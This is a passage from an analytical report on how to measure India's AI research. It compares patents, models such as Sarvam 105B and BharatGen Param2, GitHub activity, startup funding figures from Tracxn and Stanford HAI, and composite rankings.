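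More importantly, much of the best AI research is never patented. Publishing a method before filing usually makes it unpatentable in India, because it is no longer new, and many AI researchers care more about speed and reputation than about ownership. Others keep their methods secret. A list of patent holders would therefore be a bad guide to who develops the most influential AI models. IBM has the most AI grants in the world, with 9,138, and China's State Grid, an electricity company, ranks twelfth with 2,075. OpenAI is not in the top 20, but the UN report ranked it 13th for citations to its research articles, although it had published only 48.

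India's low patent count is therefore weak evidence that it lacks original AI research. Microsoft's DiskANN and Google's MuRIL, both from laboratories in Bengaluru, spread through papers and freely available code. But open publication cannot explain the whole shortfall, because Indian papers are not well represented at the leading conferences. Patents are more informative about companies, which have a stronger reason than universities to protect what they invent. Indian companies have received few patents, which is consistent with their low spending on research.

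## AI models and open-source software built in India

Much of what the leading AI companies develop does not appear in patents or papers, so models have become evidence of who does original research. Anyone with access to a new model can test it against its rivals within days. But a model's score also reflects how much its developer spent on chips and data, and a developer can get a good score using only other people's methods.

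### What "built in India" can mean

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, numbers that the developer adjusts during training. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Companies describe a product as their own AI after doing very different amounts of work on the model behind it:

| What the developer does | Example | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Sends users' questions to someone else's model through an interface | A customer-service chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT | AI labour |
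| Fine-tunes an existing model by training it further on new data | Sarvam M, which Sarvam built on the French model Mistral Small | Mostly AI labour |
| Trains a model from scratch with known methods | Sarvam 105B | Original research if others build on the model |
| Introduces a new method | Multi-head latent attention, from the Chinese company DeepSeek | Original research if others adopt the method |

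Developers and analysts sometimes fail to distinguish fine-tuning from training from scratch. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) lists OpenHathi, an early Sarvam model, as trained from scratch, but Sarvam made it by further training Meta's Llama 2. Most open models for Tamil also adapt an existing model, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a new Tamil model.

A team that trains a model from scratch has to choose the data, design the model and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. This teaches it much more of the "underground knowledge" that the Finance Ministry's economists described than fine-tuning would. Even with that experience, the team may still produce a model that contains no new idea.

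### How Epoch AI counts notable models

The most quoted national counts of AI models come from Stanford HAI, which uses a database compiled by the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or great historical importance, or if it was the best available at a task of genuine interest. It also qualifies if its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 prices and at least 1% as much as that of the most expensive model so far. Epoch AI's staff can add other models they judge equally notable.

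The usual evidence that a model was the best is its score on a recognised benchmark, meaning a standard test with at least 100 citations, a peer-reviewed paper or entries from several research groups. Odia and Santali have few established tests, so it is harder for a model to qualify through its skill in those languages.

According to its *Records*, Epoch AI credits a model to the country of the organisation that developed it. Stanford HAI uses full counting, which credits every country where an author of the model's paper works. Neither rule works well for MuRIL, a model for Indian languages from Google's laboratory in Bengaluru. Epoch AI's rule would probably credit it to the United States, while Stanford HAI's could credit India if the laboratory counts as an Indian institution.

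Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong with one each. India does not appear, but it may still have had some, because the chart covers only selected places, which account for at most 89 of the year's 95 notable models.

The list is so short that one company can greatly raise a country's rank. LG, for example, produced four of South Korea's five models. Companies alone developed 87 of the 95 models and universities alone developed one, so India's strength in university papers does little to help it on this list.

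The 2025 chart also leaves out India's largest models because Stanford HAI took its data on 12 February 2026, days before Indian developers presented the models at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models.

### Sarvam's 30B and 105B models

Sarvam trained its two largest models in India, on chips from the IndiaAI Mission, and released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Their names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. Both are mixture-of-experts models. They divide many of their parameters among 128 "experts" and use only a few experts for each token, so they can run with as little computation as a much smaller model.

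The table compares them with Sarvam's earlier models and with those of BharatGen, a university-led group that also receives public support:

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Training text | Main languages | How the developer made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-1 | About 2 billion (all) | About 4 trillion tokens | English and 10 Indian languages | From scratch |
| Sarvam M | 23.6 billion (all) | Not comparable | English and Indian languages | Fine-tuned from Mistral Small |
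| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion (2.4 billion) | 16 trillion tokens | English and 22 Indian languages | From scratch |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion (about 10 billion) | 12 trillion tokens | English and 22 Indian languages | From scratch |
| BharatGen PARAM-1 | 2.9 billion (all) | Not given here | English and Hindi | From scratch |
| BharatGen Param2 | 17 billion (2.4 billion) | Not given here | English and 22 Indian languages | Mixture of experts |

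The 22 languages are those that India's constitution lists. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, much of the models' training went to the ten most widely spoken.

Epoch AI estimates training computation with a simple rule: multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For a mixture-of-experts model, the relevant parameters are those used per token, so for Sarvam 105B:

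6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic used for training, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, the main training run needed about 500,000 GPU-hours and Sarvam 30B's needed about 160,000. The total is less than 4% of the 18 million GPU-hours that the government announced for Sarvam. The rest could have gone to later stages of training, experiments, failed runs and other models, and Sarvam may not have used all of it.

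At a commercial price of two dollars an hour, Sarvam 105B's main training run would have cost about $1 million. Epoch AI's cost threshold for notable models is higher than that, because the most expensive models have cost well over $100 million. Sarvam 105B probably does not qualify on cost unless the later stages were expensive too. It could still qualify if it has enough users or if Epoch AI accepts that it is the best model for Indian languages.

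### What is new in Sarvam's models

Most of the methods that Sarvam describes came from elsewhere. Multi-head latent attention, which Sarvam 105B uses to compress its working memory of a long text, first appeared in a DeepSeek model in 2024. Sarvam spreads work evenly among the experts in a way that DeepSeek's V3 model used earlier. After the main training, Sarvam had the models attempt problems many times and rewarded the better attempts, using a version of DeepSeek's GRPO method and an objective inspired by the Chinese company MiniMax.

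Sarvam did adapt these methods. Its training system gives more attempts to problems the model solves only some of the time, because a model learns little from problems it always or never solves. Sarvam also says its modified objective makes training more stable. These changes may be useful research, but Sarvam described them in a few sentences of a release post, which is too little detail for other researchers to judge how much each one helped.

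Sarvam's clearest technical contribution is its tokenizer for Indian scripts. A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model reads it, and one designed mainly for English can break an Odia word into many pieces, making the word slower to process and more expensive for the user. Sarvam's tokenizer covers all 22 languages and needs fewer tokens per word than the open alternatives Sarvam tested, with the largest savings in languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

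Both models therefore count as trained from scratch with known methods. This is an advance on Sarvam M, and few countries have companies that have done it at this size. Sarvam released the weights (the trained parameters), which let other developers build on the models but are not enough to repeat the training.

### How they compare with other open models

Sarvam reports good results for Sarvam 105B. On 14 standard tests, the model came first on five against three open models of similar size, and it beat one of them, GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, on all but one. At the February summit, Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said that Sarvam 105B outperformed Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026). Sarvam's published comparison shows its model ahead on five of nine tests.

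Outside testing was less favourable. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by a firm that tests AI models independently, gave each a score on an index that combines several tests:

| About 100 billion parameters | Score | About 30 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, US) | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash (Z.ai, China) | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 (Mistral, France) | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 (Nvidia, US) | 28 |
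| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai, China) | 23 | Qwen3 30B (Alibaba, China) | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect, US) | 22 | Qwen3 32B (Alibaba, China) | 17 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 | Sarvam 30B | 12 |

Sarvam M had scored 8, so the new models were a clear improvement. Artificial Analysis said that all the rivals use more parameters per token, which would explain part of the gap, but gpt-oss-120B uses only about five billion, half as many as Sarvam 105B.

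Sarvam 105B was relatively strong at multi-step tasks, beating both GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3. It was weak at difficult command-line tasks, completing 1.5% of them compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. On a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, it scored −60, because it guessed instead of answering that it did not know.

The choice of tests probably explains most of the difference between Sarvam's results and Artificial Analysis's. Developers publish results on the tests they prepared for, and many of those in Sarvam's table, such as school mathematics competitions, are common targets in training. The release post also contains at least one error, giving Sarvam 30B a score of 88.3 on a mathematics test in the text but 80.0 in the table. The 88.3 is the larger model's score.

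A higher score also doesn't show that a model is more original. INTELLECT-3 scored higher than Sarvam's model, but Prime Intellect made it by further training GLM-4.5-Air, so it did less of the development work itself than Sarvam did.

### Indian languages

Sarvam's strongest claim is about its models' performance in Indian languages, which standard tests mostly ignore. It wrote 110 questions in English and had them translated into 22 Indian languages, both in the native script and in the Latin letters that many Indians use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers and chose the better answer in each. Sarvam 105B won 90% of its comparisons on average, and Sarvam 30B won 89%.

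The test covers both ways of writing, and Sarvam published the questions so that others can repeat it. But a developer's own test is weak evidence that its model is the best. Translated English questions are also a poor test of whether a model understands Indian law, farming or customs, and Gemini may be a much better judge of Hindi than of Santali.

Foreign companies are working on the same languages. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing about 2.8 trillion tokens of training text, nearly a quarter as much as Sarvam 105B was trained on in all languages. Translated text carries over the subjects and assumptions of the original, so it cannot replace writing by Indians. But an American company can quickly narrow a lead that rests only on the amount of text. Nvidia also intends the text for other developers, so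 Indian teams could benefit from it.

### BharatGen and smaller models

BharatGen trained its first main model, PARAM-1, only on Hindi and English. Param2, which the group presented in February 2026, covers English and all of India's 22 scheduled languages and can call other software. It uses 2.4 billion parameters per token, the same as Sarvam 30B, so it should cost about as much to run. ETV Bharat reported that BharatGen trained it with Nvidia's chips and software. Param2 was therefore built in India in the sense that an Indian group trained it there, using largely American tools.

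Universities could make BharatGen's work more useful to Indian research than its size suggests. A university group can let doctoral students study how a model develops during training, while a company has reasons to keep its data and failed experiments private. The best evidence of this benefit would be papers in which outside researchers use BharatGen's models to make new findings.

Some Indian work focuses on speech, which matters because many people in India would rather talk than type. Madgula's *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (2026) describes a voice model that Gnani.ai presented at the same summit. Sarvam also announced a speech-to-text model and a text-to-speech model. Epoch AI acknowledges that its coverage of specialised areas such as audio is thinner, so its count is more likely to miss models like these.

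There is a little evidence that other developers use Indian models. *Agaram 2.5B* compares its new model with Sarvam-1, which suggests that Sarvam-1 has become a reference point for Tamil. Comparison is a modest form of use. Counting the outside models and papers that build on Sarvam's or BharatGen's weights would be more informative than either group's test scores.

### The dispute over Chinese models

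In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs AI models on computers in India for customers to use. It offers Sarvam's own model and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reported that many people objected online because Sarvam had received public support and become a symbol of Indian independence in AI. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that the company's other founder, Vivek Raghavan, had warned against dependence on foreign models that same week.

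The founders replied that the service runs on chips that private investors paid for and earns money to train Sarvam's own models. Raghavan added that customers' data stays in India. On 25 November S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the government had found no misuse of its support, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026).

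If the chips are separate, Sarvam did not divert the subsidy. The episode is better evidence of what customers want. Sarvam said it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model. Sarvam's documentation warns that an earlier version, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is "not tuned for Indian languages" and recommends Sarvam 105B for those. Sarvam's model therefore has its own use, but customers evidently want the Chinese ones for general work.

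Running DeepSeek's model efficiently takes skill, but it is AI labour because DeepSeek did the research. Sarvam could use the income to fund more research, or the service could gradually become its main business. The size and originality of Sarvam's next model will show which has happened.

### Should India build models or uses for them?

Nandan Nilekani co-founded the software-services company Infosys and was the main architect of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. Since 2024 he has argued that India should leave building giant models to rich American companies, use those models to help create data and train small ones, and concentrate on services that improve life for large numbers of Indians.

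Developments since then have strengthened part of his case. Sarvam 105B trails models that anyone can download for free. Good foreign models are also cheap to use. Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* lists an introductory price of 14 rupees, about 15 US cents, per million input tokens. A hospital or bank that wants a working service has little reason to pay for a new model.

Another part of his case has weakened, because a mid-sized model no longer costs billions of dollars to build. If the estimate above is about right, the main runs for both Sarvam models would have cost less than $1.5 million at commercial prices. Staff, data and experiments cost far more, but a government programme with a budget of more than $1 billion could afford the total.

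Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the American AI company Perplexity, replied to Nilekani in January 2025 that India should do both, because it must not neglect the skills of training models. For research, this is the most persuasive reply, because people who have only used finished models are unlikely to invent a better way to train one.

Supporters of Indian models also cite independence. Raghavan argues that Indians who use foreign services give up both money and data. But running an open foreign model on computers in India also avoids this, as with Token Factory, and a foreign government cannot take back a model that Indians have already downloaded. The stronger worry is that Chinese companies could stop releasing their best models, and India would then need people who can train replacements. India therefore has a reason to keep the ability to train good models, even if they are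 not the world's best.

The government argues in the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) that models must learn from Indian languages and local data to be relevant. Fine-tuning a foreign model on good Indian data may achieve much of this at lower cost, so the argument supports spending on data at least as much as spending on training from scratch.

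A third option, besides building models or applying them, is to fund research on new methods. This research needs far less computing per project than a large model, but it has received very little support. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite an analysis by ThePrint of 304 approvals for subsidised computing up to October 2026. Developers of foundation models received 83% of the money, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%.

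India needs a few teams that can train a good model from start to finish, and it now has at least two. Another model built with known methods would add less to Indian research than many small experiments by university groups. If the government moved a tenth of the model developers' subsidy to researchers, the researchers' share would rise about elevenfold.

### Open-source software on GitHub

Most AI software consists of things other than models, such as tools for preparing data, training models and building applications. Developers share much of it on the website GitHub, where users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. About 5.6 million AI projects were on the site in 2025, but only 206,880 had ten or more stars.

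India accounted for 5.2% of the projects with at least ten stars, according to Stanford HAI, compared with 31.7% for the United States and 11.0% for China. India's projects had about 2.5 million of the 69.8 million stars that AI projects had accumulated, or 3.6%. Dividing stars by projects gives a rough average for each place:

| | Share of projects | Share of stars | Stars per project |
|---|---|---|---|
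| United States | 31.7% | 43.0% | About 460 |
| China | 11.0% | 12.9% | About 400 |
| Europe | 24.5% | 18.6% | About 260 |
| India | 5.2% | 3.6% | About 230 |

The project share measures India's contribution to software that at least a few people have noticed. The star share measures the total attention that software attracts, and India's is far smaller than Europe's or the United States'. Indian projects average about as many stars as European ones but only about half as many as American ones. A few very popular projects can raise a country's average, so the typical Indian project may differ less from the typical American one than these figures suggest.

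Both shares are well below India's 10% to 12% share of AI papers. India has a large number of software engineers, but many write code that belongs to an employer or client and never appears on GitHub. Older projects have also had more time to collect stars, which favours the United States, where developers created nearly 80% of the AI projects with at least ten stars in 2011.

GitHub stars are weak evidence of original research, because a tutorial or a list of prompts can collect thousands while a new training method may interest only a few specialists. GitHub assigns projects to India by the location of the user's internet connection, so an American employer's code probably counts as Indian if an engineer in Bengaluru shares it. Chinese developers often use other sites, so GitHub data understates China's share and slightly overstates every other country's.

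A better measure than bookmarks would be how many other projects need a piece of Indian software to run. Developers can bookmark a project without ever opening it, but they rarely build on code that does not work.

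## AI startups and whether they do research

Most of the Indian companies that train their own AI models, including Sarvam, are startups. But most Indian AI startups build products on models from companies such as OpenAI and Google instead of training their own, so the number of startups and the money they raise are poor measures of research.

### How data providers count AI startups

Tracxn, an Indian firm that tracks startups, counted more than 1,700 "AI-native" companies in February 2026, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sovereign AI Push Gains Pace* (2026). The Centre for Society and Policy had found more than 2,100 in older Tracxn data. Tracxn may since have narrowed its category or removed companies that closed. The centre warned that Tracxn does not separate startups from established companies.

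*100 Top AI Start-ups in India* (2026), by the diaspora network Indiaspora and the consultancy Zinnov, counts more than 3,100 AI startups, including companies that add AI to other products. To qualify, a company must have been founded in 2015 or later and have a prototype, founders of Indian origin, and its headquarters or main development work in India. Analytics Insight (2026), a technology news site, reports that the government recognises more than 3,500 AI companies as startups.

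Stanford HAI counted 108 newly funded AI companies in India in 2025, the fourth most in the world after the United States (1,953), Britain (172) and China (161). Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026) explains that the data come from the firm Quid, which searches company descriptions and websites for AI keywords and keeps companies that have raised more than $1.5 million.

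None of these definitions requires a company to do research. When Indiaspora and Zinnov surveyed more than 250 startups, 47% worked on applications and 21% on foundation models. The 21% probably includes many companies that only adapt existing models, because Indiaspora's list of the top 100 startups puts only four in its model-developer category. Indiaspora classes only Sarvam and Krutrim as foundation-model companies among the 43 on the list founded in 2021 or later, and describes the group as building on models such as GPT, Claude and Llama.

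### Signs that a startup does research

A research company pays people to develop new methods, findings or models that others can build on, while a product company uses existing ones to make something customers will buy. Many companies do both, but four signs help show which kind of work dominates.

| Sign | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Outside researchers use the company's results | A report gives only a product's test scores |
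| Models | The company trains a model from scratch and explains its methods | The company fine-tunes someone else's model |
| Patents | Later patents cite a patent that an office has granted | The company has filed applications that no examiner has read |
| Research staff | Employees have time to develop methods and permission to publish them | Job titles include "AI scientist" |

Qure.ai, a Mumbai company whose software reads medical scans, does well on all four. In 2018 The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published its researchers' study of a system that finds bleeding and fractures in head scans. The researchers developed and tested the system on more than 300,000 scans from Indian hospitals and clinics. They also released 491 scans with radiologists' readings, which other research groups have since used to test their own systems. The neural networks were modified versions of known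 designs, so the original contributions were the medical finding and the data. The company has a US patent on its approach.

Sarvam's models are stronger evidence of research than its papers. It trained two large models from scratch and released them, but it described its changes to other developers' methods only briefly. Both founders have doctorates. Patents are a poor test of whether a company like Sarvam does research, because Indian law does not allow patents on algorithms as such.

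Neysa, also in Mumbai, rents out computing power and the software to run AI models that its customers choose. Keeping thousands of chips working together is difficult, but it is AI labour rather than research unless Neysa's engineers develop methods that others adopt, and the company is not known for any. Neysa raised $600 million in 2026, more than any other Indian AI startup.

### Two funding figures for 2025

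Indian AI startups raised just over $643 million across 100 deals in 2025, according to Tracxn data in TechCrunch's *India startup funding hits $11B in 2025 as investors grow more selective*. Stanford HAI puts private investment in Indian AI that year at $4.09 billion, more than six times as much.

Part of the gap comes from timing, because TechCrunch published its article in December, before Tracxn had recorded every deal. By February 2026 Tracxn had raised its figure for 2025 to $856 million. In November it put the first nine months of 2025 at $822 million across 149 rounds, more rounds than it had first found for the whole year.

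The two data firms also cover different investments. Tracxn counts startups' sales of shares, while Quid includes private equity, which often goes to older companies. Such choices can change the total substantially. Bain's *India Venture Capital Report 2026* (2026) puts all venture and growth investment in India in 2025 at about $16 billion, 45% more than TechCrunch's total of $11 billion. Adding 45% to Tracxn's revised AI figure gives about $1.2 billion, still less than a third of Stanford HAI's figure.

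Most of the remaining gap probably comes from different definitions of an AI company. An insurer or a delivery company that mentions machine learning on its website can pass a keyword search, and everything it raises counts as AI investment. This affects India more than the United States, where most of the money goes to companies that any definition would include. TechCrunch reported Tracxn's total for the United States as $121 billion, and Stanford HAI's total is $285.9 billion, only 2.4 times as much.

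Tracxn's figure is the better measure of funding for companies whose main business is AI. Stanford HAI's is closer to the total raised by all companies that use AI, which is relevant to adoption but not very relevant to research.

### The $3.94 billion quarter

In spring 2026 Analytics Insight reported that Indian AI startups had raised $3.94 billion across 238 deals between January and March. In its article *How Indian AI Startups Raised $3.94 Billion in Just Three Months*, Mishra compared this with the $643 million raised in all of 2025 and called it proof that investors see India as an AI powerhouse. But the 2026 figure uses a different definition, which covers "AI and tech-enabled" startups. Analytics Insight's *10 Indian AI Startups That Defined the First Quarter of 2026* lists a company that helps farmers store and sell grain and another that manages wealth.

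Half of the total came from two deals, Neysa's $600 million and a $1.37 billion agriculture deal in convertible debt, which is a loan that the lender can turn into shares. DealStreetAsia's *India Deal Review* (2026) put the quarter's four largest startup deals at $1.8 billion combined. Neysa and the agriculture deal alone add up to $1.97 billion, so it cannot have counted both. It probably left out the agriculture deal because it was a loan.

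Data centres received at least 15% of the quarter's total, the $600 million that went to Neysa. They received at most 38%, the $1.48 billion that Mishra gives for all infrastructure. The true share is probably close to a third, because Nxtra, the data-centre business of the telecoms company Airtel, raised another $710 million that quarter, according to Entrepreneur India's *Delhi NCR Startups Raise USD 1.7 Bn in Q1 2026* (2026). Mishra's infrastructure total probably includes Nxtra. Otherwise the 50 infrastructure deals besides Neysa's would have averaged about $18 million, twice the average for the quarter's smaller deals.

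Neysa, Nxtra and the agriculture deal would then account for $2.68 billion, or 68%. Tracxn's narrower count for the same quarter was $674 million across 14 startups (Mukherjee, 2026, *14 Indian AI startups raise over ₹6,400 cr in 1st quarter*). Excluding Neysa, the other 13 raised $74 million.

### Funding up to late 2026

Indian AI companies raised a record $1.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 96% from a year earlier, according to Tracxn figures reported in IANS's *India AI funding nearly doubles to record $1.6 billion in Jan-Sep* (2026).

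| Tracxn's figures for Indian AI companies | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $822 million | $1.6 billion |
| Funding rounds | 149 | 87 |
| Companies funded for the first time | 60 | 24 |
| Seed funding (the earliest rounds) | About $119 million | $69 million |
| Investors | 169 | 111 |

The previous full-year peak was $1.1 billion in 2022. But the ten largest rounds raised 90% of the 2026 money, leaving an average of about $2 million for each of the other 77. Sarvam raised $345 million in two rounds, and together with Neysa it accounted for about 59% of the total. All other startups combined raised roughly $670 million, about a fifth less than the whole sector had raised a year earlier.

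The fall in new companies matters more for future research than the record does. If the number of startups getting their first funding stays at 24 in nine months instead of 60, fewer teams will have the chance to try an unusual idea. Investors were not avoiding startups in general, since Indian technology companies together raised $10.3 billion in the same nine months, 7% more than a year earlier (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India tech funding rises 7% to $10.3 billion in 9M 2026*). AI's share of that money rose from about 8% to 16%.

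India received 0.4% of the $383.5 billion that AI companies raised worldwide and ranked ninth. Its share of AI papers is at least 25 times as large. By Stanford HAI's wider definition, India received 1.2% of the world's private AI investment in 2025 and ranked sixth.

Three Indian AI companies became unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Neysa and Sarvam reached that valuation in under three years, Business Standard (2026) reported. But a valuation is weak evidence of progress. Business Standard's *India's VC funding for startups stays flat at $10.9 billion in 2026* (2026) described Neysa's valuation as rising from $800 million to $1.4 billion, but that $600 million increase is exactly what investors had just put in.

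Figures for recent quarters can also change long afterwards. Business Standard dates Sarvam's first round of 2026, worth $255 million, to January. Tracxn's first-quarter total is too small to include it, so Tracxn must have added the round later.

Funding for companies that build AI for Indian languages is even more concentrated. Das (2026) reported in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* that Sarvam raised 87% of the $399 million these companies received in 2026. The others raised $54 million, up from $23 million the year before. Das also reported that an American export-control order against Anthropic's models in June had encouraged investors to back Indian models.

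### Founders with PhDs

Outlook Business compared the 20 AI startups that had raised the most money in India with the 20 that had raised the most in the United States, using Tracxn's data:

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Founders with a PhD | 3 of 35 (9%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Average money raised | $13 million | $2.8 billion |
| Funding stage | 14 of 20 at seed stage, none at Series B or later | More than half at Series B or later |

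Startups usually raise a seed round, then a Series A, then a Series B. Outlook Business counts a company as growth-stage from Series B. Of the three Indian founders with doctorates, two founded Sarvam. Only three of the 20 Indian companies were working on foundation models: Sarvam, Krutrim and OnFinance, which is developing one for financial firms.

The Indian list cannot contain the 20 best-funded AI startups of all ages. Its top 20 averaged $13 million, but 13 companies in Indiaspora's top 100 had each raised more than $50 million. Qure.ai had raised a Series D round by 2024. The American average implies a total of $56 billion for the 20 companies, but Entrepreneur India reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone had raised about $170 billion. Outlook Business may have used older data, or Tracxn may have listed only startups founded in the last few years.

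The claim that India has no growth-stage AI startup of its own was therefore true only of the companies on that list, and is now out of date even for young companies. Neysa and Sarvam, both headquartered in India, raised Series B rounds in 2026. Most other Indian AI startups are still small. Only 24 of the 87 rounds in the first nine months of 2026 were Series A or later, down from 36 a year earlier.

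The difference in doctorates is harder to dismiss. No newer count of founders' degrees is available, but only a drastic change in the companies listed could close a gap between 9% and 53%. The gap does not show that PhDs make startups succeed. Choosing companies by the money they have raised favours those that train large models, because training is expensive, and these companies tend to have researchers as founders. The American list therefore contains more research companies. Founders' degrees also don't show whether employees have doctorates, since an engineer without one can hire people who do.

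### Where the companies are

Karnataka, the state whose capital is Bengaluru, has about 36% of India's AI firms and has received 51% of their funding, according to a July 2026 brief from the Centre for Society and Policy. The brief uses Tracxn data from September 2025 or earlier.

| State | Share of AI firms | Share of AI funding |
|---|---|---|
| Karnataka | 36% | 51% |
| Tamil Nadu | 6% | 18% |
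| Maharashtra | 15% | 11% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 5% | 10% |

Nearly all of Karnataka's AI firms are in Bengaluru. Eastern, north-eastern and central India together have about 3% of the country's AI firms, although many of their states have young populations. Bihar, with well over 100 million people, has one firm in the data.

A city's share of AI firms changes slowly, but a single deal can change its share of funding. Mumbai's share of AI funding rose from 2% in the first nine months of 2025 to 48% in the same months of 2026. Neysa accounted for almost four-fifths of Mumbai's total, and Sarvam for almost half of Bengaluru's, which was 44% of the national total.

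Bengaluru's lead helps research companies because Microsoft, Google and the Indian Institute of Science all have laboratories there, so founders can hire researchers who already live in the city. Chennai has more research papers but only 4% to 5% of the firms in the centre's data, so publishing a lot does not seem to be enough to produce many startups.

### Why companies register abroad

Eighteen of Indiaspora's top 100 startups are legally based in the United States. They have Indian founders and do most of their development in India, where they employ more than 3,000 engineers.

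Access to money is one reason Indian startups move their headquarters to the United States. American investors know American company law and prefer contracts they can enforce at home. Y Combinator, an American startup accelerator, has long required Indian founders to set up a parent company abroad. Indiaspora found that startups with American headquarters raised an average of $18.5 million, about twice the $8.9 million raised by those with Indian headquarters. But the 100 companies together raised $2.9 billion, or $29 million each on average, which is more than either figure, so Indiaspora probably left out the largest companies or used medians. Moving may also not explain the gap, since the startups that American investors already want are the most likely to move.

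Slow sales are another reason. Selling AI to a large company takes 9 to 18 months in India, compared with 3 to 6 months in the United States, according to Indiaspora. A startup with little cash may run out of money before the sale closes. One founder in the survey complained of poor access to government officials and was thinking of moving to the United States.

Some Indian startups have moved their legal home back to India. The payments company PhonePe moved from Singapore in 2022, which cost its investors about $1 billion in Indian tax, and the investment platform Groww later returned from the United States. Both wanted to list on Indian stock exchanges. There is no good evidence that AI startups are following them. Few are ready to go public, and IANS reported that no Indian AI company listed in the first nine months of 2026.

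AI startups have new reasons to stay in India. The IndiaAI Mission gives Indian developers cheap computing power, and Sarvam remains an Indian company although it plans to open an office in San Francisco. To test whether startups have become less likely to leave, an analyst could compare where those founded in 2020 and in 2025 were registered a year after founding. Counting only the companies that return would miss those that leave in the same year.

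Where a startup is registered also affects the national counts. Emergent, which makes an AI tool for building software, is among the ten Indian startups that raised the most in 2026, according to Business Standard, but Outlook Business calls it an American company with a founder of Indian origin. If it is counted as American, any patents it obtains would be American-owned.

### Do startups lead to research or follow it?

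Outlook Business argues that success in AI still depends on new technology, and that founders need research training to create it. It says American universities help professors and doctoral students start companies, while Indian universities judge professors largely on administration and the number of papers they publish. As a result, it argues, few researchers become founders, so investors see few successes and grow more cautious. Prayank Swaroop, a partner at the investment firm Accel, similarly told TechCrunch that India would need time to build research depth before it could compete in foundation models.

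Sarvam's history supports this view. Before Pratyush Kumar co-founded the company in 2023, he helped start AI4Bharat, a laboratory at IIT Madras that publishes translation models and datasets for Indian languages. Nandan Nilekani, who doubts that India should build giant models, gave the laboratory 360 million rupees (about $4.5 million) in 2022. Sarvam, which grew partly out of this work, raised more than 70 times as much in 2026.

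The opposite view is that startups come first and pay for research later. Products bring in money, customers supply data, and engineers discover problems that existing methods cannot solve. Qure.ai published its Lancet study two years after it started, using data that a university group would have struggled to collect. In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder has no doctorate. Kim and Lee found that corporate research is the main source of patents, which also suggests that a country needs companies that do research.

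But these companies did research because their founders wanted to. Qure.ai's chief executive had a doctorate from an American university, and DeepSeek hired researchers from the beginning. India's software-services companies are a better test of whether commercial success alone leads to research. After three decades of growth, they spend only 1.4% of their sales on research and development.

Many of today's product startups are likely to follow the same path. Those in Indiaspora's top 100 that were founded in 2021 or later have raised $6 million on average, and more than half of the startups in its survey rely on their founders' own money or on individual investors. Competition is pushing them to become more distinctive, because a product that only adds a chat window to someone else's model is easy to copy. Indiaspora advises them to specialise in one industry and collect data that others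 lack, which can make a good business without any new method. Activate, an Indian investment firm that contributed to Indiaspora's publication, predicts that India "won't build the next OpenAI" and sees the opportunity in applications.

There is stronger evidence that research startups come from existing research than that product startups later take up research. Startup money matters most once a team has a promising method and needs more chips, data and staff than a university can provide. The government's new innovation fund supports the same stage. If India wants more companies like Sarvam, it probably needs more laboratories like AI4Bharat, which cost far less than the companies that come out of them.

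## How international rankings combine these indicators

In November 2025 Stanford HAI ranked India third in the world for AI, behind the United States and China. In Stanford's own data, however, India has 0.4% of the world's AI patent grants and does not appear on the latest chart of notable models. India can still rank third because the ranking uses a composite index, a single score calculated from many indicators. Its place depends on which indicators Stanford HAI chooses and how much weight it gives each one.

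### From many indicators to one score

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford builds its index of AI "vibrancy", meaning the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. The 2024 edition compared 36 countries on 42 indicators, sorted into eight groups called pillars.

Nobody can add papers to dollars, so Stanford first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

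score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The top country gets 100 and the bottom one gets 0. In 2023 private investment in AI was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. China ranked second but scored only about 12, if the lowest country had close to nothing. A country's score can also fall while its own figure rises. If American investment doubled and China's grew by half, China's score would drop to about 9.

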